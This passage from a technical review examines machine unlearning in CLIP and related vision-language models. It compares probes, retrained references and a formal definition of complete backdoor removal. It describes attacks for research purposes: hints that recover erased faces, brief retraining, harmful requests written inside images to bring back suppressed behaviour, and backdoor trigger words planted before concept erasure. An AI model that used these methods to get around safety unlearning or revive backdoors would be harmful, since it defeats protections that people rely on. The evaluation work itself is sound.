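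Further boundary unlearning didn't solve the problem. After 20 passes on CIFAR-10, the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the retained classes was only 21.8%. On the X-rays, the gap was still 15.9 points. A gap below zero is no better. UNSIR scored 13.3 points below the retrained model on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on the retained classes was 23.3%. Yu and colleagues therefore require the score to be close to the reference, whether above or below it.

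When the forget set was a random 5% or 10% of the images instead of a class, their probes' accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for every method and for the retrained model. Whether a picture was removed is not a visual property, so the embedding has no direction for it that a linear classifier could find. If Anna wanted only one holiday photograph removed, an auditor would need membership inference rather than a probe. If she appears in hundreds of photographs, her case is more like the removal of a class.

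### CLIP after the text link is cut

Pujol Vidal and colleagues ran linear probes on CLIP and its hyperbolic counterpart, MERU, after alignment calibration had removed the concept of dogs. The table gives the probes' accuracy on dogs.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, probe | MERU, zero-shot | MERU, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| STL-10 | 83.1% | 92.4% | 38.0% | 93.6% |
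| Pet breeds | 31.5% | 87.5% | 10.8% | 86.7% |

MERU and CLIP differ greatly in zero-shot accuracy but hardly at all under the probe. MERU's apparently complete forgetting on CIFAR-10 therefore came from a change in how images matched captions, since its image encoder separated dogs from other things about as well as CLIP's did. Pujol Vidal and colleagues draw the same conclusion. It follows from the method, which acts on the similarity between images and captions and has no term that mixes dog pictures with pictures of other animals.

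The probe table has no scores for the original models or for retrained ones, so we cannot tell how much of the 85.2% is excess. A later experiment in the same study provides a partial control. On a dataset of flower species, the probe scored 95.4% on CLIP both when only dogs had been removed and when dogs, cats, food and plants had all been removed, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 44.7% to 19.2%. On a food dataset, the probe scored 84.5% before food was removed and 84.3% afterwards. Unlearning plants and food therefore weakened the link between images and text, but the image encoder lost almost no information that a linear classifier could use.

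Even a retrained model might have scored highly. The forget set for dogs contained about 512,000 pairs from Reddit communities devoted to dogs. The retained data included other communities where people also post dogs, such as one for animals in general. A CLIP model retrained on that data would still have learned something about dogs from both pictures and captions, and this knowledge would not be a failure of unlearning.

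#### A CLIP model trained without the concept

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, did train the missing reference, though on a small scale. They wanted a fair test of few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new class from a handful of examples. CLIP has already learned most benchmark classes from the web, so they first make it forget them. To check that unlearning classes is a fair substitute for never having learned them, they trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, some on all the data and others without the classes related to dogs, birds or vehicles.

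They unlearned the same classes from the full model with an adapted version of SSD (selective synaptic dampening). SSD estimates how important each weight *θ*ᵢ is for the forget set (*F*ᶠᵢ) and for the retain set (*F*ʳᵢ), then shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the forget set:

$$
\theta_i\;\rightarrow\;\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F^{r}_i}{F^{f}_i},\,1\right)\theta_i\qquad\text{if } F^{f}_i>\alpha F^{r}_i
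$$

With *α* = 2 and *λ* = 1, a weight with an importance of 8 for the forget set and 2 for the retain set shrinks to a quarter of its size, while a weight with importances of 3 and 2 does not change.

Kravets and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the models trained without the classes, using zero-shot accuracy and 14 few-shot methods. The averages below for the 13 existing methods are calculated from their results for each method.

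| Removed classes | Zero-shot: trained without / unlearned | 13 few-shot methods: trained without / unlearned | SEPRES: trained without / unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6.0% / 4.3% | 5.3% / 5.5% | 9.7% / 17.0% |
| Birds | 8.2% / 4.3% | 7.2% / 8.6% | 17.5% / 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 7.0% / 5.4% | 7.5% / 6.8% | 19.9% / 24.2% |

The SEPRES paper concludes that unlearning classes and training without them have a similar effect. That holds for the 13 existing methods it tested, but not for SEPRES, the paper's own method and the best learner of the 14. SEPRES did about twice as well on birds when the model had trained on them and then unlearned them as when it had never trained on them. It changes the prompts inside the model and also adds learned vectors to the final text embeddings, so it can adapt more than most of the other methods. Its advantage on the unlearned models suggests that they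 had kept useful information about birds and dogs that weaker learners did not recover.

The unlearned models had trained on more pictures, so another possible explanation is that their image features were better in general. They were also more accurate on the classes they were meant to keep, for example 56% against 52% in the experiment on birds. A linear probe on both kinds of model would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include one.

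The study by Kravets and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the probes on alignment calibration. SSD can shrink weights anywhere in CLIP, including those that form the image features, whereas alignment calibration targets the link between images and captions. Pujol Vidal and colleagues also trained their probes on the benchmarks' training sets, while a few-shot method uses one to sixteen images per class. With so little data, poor accuracy may mean only that the information is hard to find. An experiment that combined Kravets and colleagues' better reference with Pujol Vidal and colleagues' more sensitive test of the image encoder would be much more informative than either study, and it is feasible at the scale of ImageNet.

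The larger experiment by Kravets and colleagues also works as a recovery test. They unlearned seven datasets, one at a time, from a pretrained CLIP. SEPRES then reached an average accuracy of 32.7% with one example per class and 76.9% with sixteen. They present this as evidence that SEPRES learns new classes well, but it might also mean that the unlearned classes were easy to recover. Distinguishing these explanations would require a CLIP model of the same size trained without the seven datasets, which they did not have.

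### What a plot of clusters can show

Unlearning papers often illustrate their results with two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP plots. Both methods try to keep close neighbours together but do not preserve group sizes or the distances between groups, and a different setting or random start can change the picture. A plot can suggest that a forgotten class still forms a group, but it can't measure the group's separation from other classes or show what caused it.

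The X-ray plots by Yu and colleagues don't show that forgetting failed, although the researchers treat them as visual confirmation that it was an illusion. The forgotten class formed a clear cluster in the unlearned model, but it formed almost the same cluster in the retrained model, which had never trained on that class. The unlearned model therefore passes the comparison on these plots. The evidence against it is the probe's excess of 15 points, which the plots don't show.

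Overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove erasure either, since two groups of points, one directly above the other, look like a single group from above. Kravets and colleagues plotted bird pictures with UMAP and found that the removed classes were more scattered and mixed with other classes in both the unlearned model and the one trained without birds. This fits their argument, but a linear classifier using hundreds of dimensions might separate groups that overlap in two. *InverTune*'s account of its triggered clusters was persuasive because it included distances in the original space. For unlearning, a simple equivalent would be the share of each forgotten picture's ten nearest neighbours that show the same concept, measured in both the unlearned and the retrained model.

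### Getting an erased concept back

Probes measure what an outsider could extract from the embeddings, while recovery tests check whether the model itself can be made to use the concept again. Most recent recovery tests concern larger systems that answer questions about images or generate them, so their results apply only partly to CLIP.

#### Hints in the prompt

Lin, Jia and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL forget the faces of three celebrities and then added a hint to the question. The hint for the football manager Alex Ferguson described a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams. After unlearning with SLUG, the model named the forgotten people in about 4% of pictures without hints and 33% with them.

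Some of that increase comes from the hint narrowing down the possible answers rather than from leftover memory. The original model also improved with hints, from 77% to 90%. After SLUG, recognition of the seven people the model was supposed to retain rose from 21% to 58% with hints, so the hints repaired unintended damage as well as deliberate forgetting. The right control would be a model trained on text about Ferguson but never on his face, since it might produce his name from the hint alone. Some methods resisted hints, including HFRU, which retrains only the vision encoder and stayed at 0.3% with or without them.

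With CLIP, the same kind of hint can come from a caption instead of a question. If unlearning has separated Anna's photographs from the name "Anna Berg", a search for "the architect Anna Berg at her office in Oslo" might still find some of them. Much of that match would come from the office, so a tester would have to compare the results with those for the same caption with a different name. The CLIP unlearning studies discussed here don't report such a test.

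#### Brief retraining

Training on just 1% of the forget set undid most of SLUG's forgetting in Qwen2.5-VL. With 500 pictures per person and a fifth held back for testing, that is about 12 pictures for all three people. The forgetting produced by Mmunlearner, which also updates only selected weights, weakened significantly only when Lin and colleagues used half of the forget set, or three quarters if they also reworded the question. Training on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures did not bring the faces back after any of the methods and mostly damaged what the models should have kept.

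The original model supplied the labels for the retraining. An attacker who had that model would have no reason to restore the erased copy, but one who knew the three names could write the labels by hand. A more serious problem is that the experiment lacked a control model that had never learned these faces. Three people are few enough that such a model might have learned them from the retraining alone.

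This risk applies to CLIP more directly than the others do, because anyone with the public weights can fine-tune them. Retraining restored a patch backdoor after CleanCLIP, and the few-shot results suggest that unlearned object classes can return too. Neither experiment included a control model of the same size. None of these studies fine-tuned an unlearned CLIP on a few photographs of a person it had been made to forget.

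#### Queries through the other modality

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three models that accept both text and images to unlearn harmful behaviour, using examples in one modality, and then tested them with harmful requests in the other. Unlearning with text carried over well to images. The reverse worked less well, and how well depended on how the model combines text and images. According to an automated safety classifier, LLaVA still answered 10 of 72 text requests harmfully (13.9%), down from 36.1% before unlearning.

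The transfer from text to images was good but fragile. When Balaji and colleagues wrote the harmful requests inside pictures in many styles, they recovered much of the suppressed behaviour in all three models. Their training also taught the models to refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse in one situation may still have the knowledge and use it in another. The experiment therefore tests how widely a safety measure applies more than whether a concept has been erased.

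CLIP does not refuse queries, but a tester can still try to recover an erased association in several ways. Editing only the text encoder leaves image-to-image search unchanged. Text inside an image might also get around such an edit, though this is an open question. Backdoors triggered by an overlaid word show that CLIP's image encoder responds to text in pictures, so a tester could write "Anna Berg" on a blank image and search for photographs with similar embeddings.

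#### Links planted before the erasure

An attacker who expects the owner of a text-to-image model to erase a person or a type of content can also plant a backdoor beforehand that links a meaningless word to it. When the owner then erases the concept under its ordinary name, the usual prompts stop working, but the attacker's word still produces the pictures. Work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 found that such backdoors can survive concept erasure.

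This weakness should exist in CLIP wherever a method depends on the name. Someone could post Anna's photographs with an invented word in the captions before she asks for removal. Redirecting "Anna Berg" in the text encoder would not remove the link between the invented word and her photographs. A method that moved her photographs elsewhere in the embedding space would probably weaken both links. This is a prediction from how the methods work. The unlearning studies on CLIP described here didn't plant a second link before erasing the first, and a test that used only the known name could not detect one.

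### A formal definition of complete removal

Zhu, Wei and colleagues, who developed the BI-BAU defence, give a formal definition of complete backdoor unlearning. They treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: learning the clean data, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. Let *f*<sub>c</sub> be the model after the first task and *f*<sub>u</sub> the model after the last. Unlearning is complete if

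$$
\sum_{x\in X_{\text{clean}}}\lVert f_u(x)-f_c(x)\rVert^2=0
\quad\text{and}\quad
\sum_{x\in X_{\text{poisoned}}}\lVert f_u(x)-f_c(x)\rVert^2=0
$$

So the cleaned model has to give the same output as the clean model on every image, with or without the trigger. An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is not enough, because a cleaned model that mistook a dog in a triggered image for a cat would still fail if the clean model recognised the dog.

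Zhu, Wei and colleagues' own method, BI-BAU, doesn't meet this standard. It lowered average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about six points, so the first sum can't be zero. Even the idealised version, in which the defender has the real trigger, lost three points. They describe their aim as approximating complete unlearning, and the definition is more useful as a target than as a pass-or-fail test.

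#### Which clean model?

In practice, a model usually learns the backdoor together with the clean data or before it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that the order can be changed for the analysis because the two tasks hardly interfere with each other, though they note that this is less true of some attacks. If an attacker has fine-tuned a backdoor into OpenAI's CLIP, the order is literally correct and the clean model is available for comparison. (An owner who knew that would just go back to it.)

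If the poison was in the data from the start, there is no single clean model to compare against. Two clean training runs give slightly different outputs, so even they would fail an exact comparison. A workable definition therefore needs a tolerance, and the natural way to set it is to measure the spread among several retrained models, as Yong and colleagues did with CKA. Training even one such model is expensive for CLIP at full scale, and measuring the spread requires several.

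#### Which output?

The definition was written for classifiers, which have one output per class. CLIP's output could mean the winning caption, the cosine similarities or the embedding itself, and the choice matters.

Suppose the cleaned and the clean CLIP have the same text encoder and give an image the embeddings *u* and *u*′. If both models give the image the same cosine with every caption in a list, then

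$$
V^{\top}(u-u')=0
$$

where the columns of *V* are the caption embeddings. With ten captions and embeddings of 512 numbers, at least 502 independent directions remain in which the two embeddings could differ unnoticed. This is the gap that the proof by Yong and colleagues exploits. But if the captions are varied enough to span the whole space, the only solution is *u* = *u*′. CLIP accepts any text, so an auditor can keep adding captions, which isn't possible with a ten-class classifier.

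Comparing all the cosines over thousands of varied captions is a much stronger test than comparing only the top-scoring caption for each image. If all the cosines matched, a linear probe would give the same answers for both models on the tested images, and CKA between the two would be 1. But caption embeddings lie fairly close together, so differences between the image embeddings in some directions would change the cosines only slightly and be easy to miss. Comparing the image embeddings directly would be simpler where the text encoder hasn't changed.

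The measures described earlier can't replace this comparison. Models with equal probe scores can still produce different outputs, as SCRUB's result showed, and CKA and the backdoor existence coefficient don't measure the strength of a response. Each measure can detect a difference from the clean model, but a model can score well on one and fail another.

#### Which images?

The definition covers only the images in the two sets, and the attacks that reactivate a backdoor use images outside them. For their analysis, Zhu, Wei and colleagues use an approximation in which the output changes in a straight line with the weights:

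$$
f_u(x)-f_c(x)\approx\nabla_{\theta}f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_c)
$$

The left side can be zero for every image in both sets even if the weights *θ*<sub>u</sub> and *θ*<sub>c</sub> differ. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while 100,000 images with ten outputs each impose at most a million conditions. In this approximation, there are at least ten million independent ways to change the weights without changing the outputs for those images. Some of these changes could affect how the model responds to a slightly altered trigger, or how quickly it relearns the backdoor. A model could therefore satisfy the definition of complete unlearning and still have a backdoor that can be reactivated.

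One could extend the second condition to every image whose trigger is within some distance *ρ* of the original trigger, the range that the reactivation attacks search, but no test can check them all. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen triggered images produces the target, the true rate for images chosen in the same way is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one altered trigger that works on many images. If a determined search finds such a trigger in the cleaned model but not in the clean model, the removal was incomplete. If it finds none in the cleaned model, that result holds only for that search method and that limit on *ρ*.
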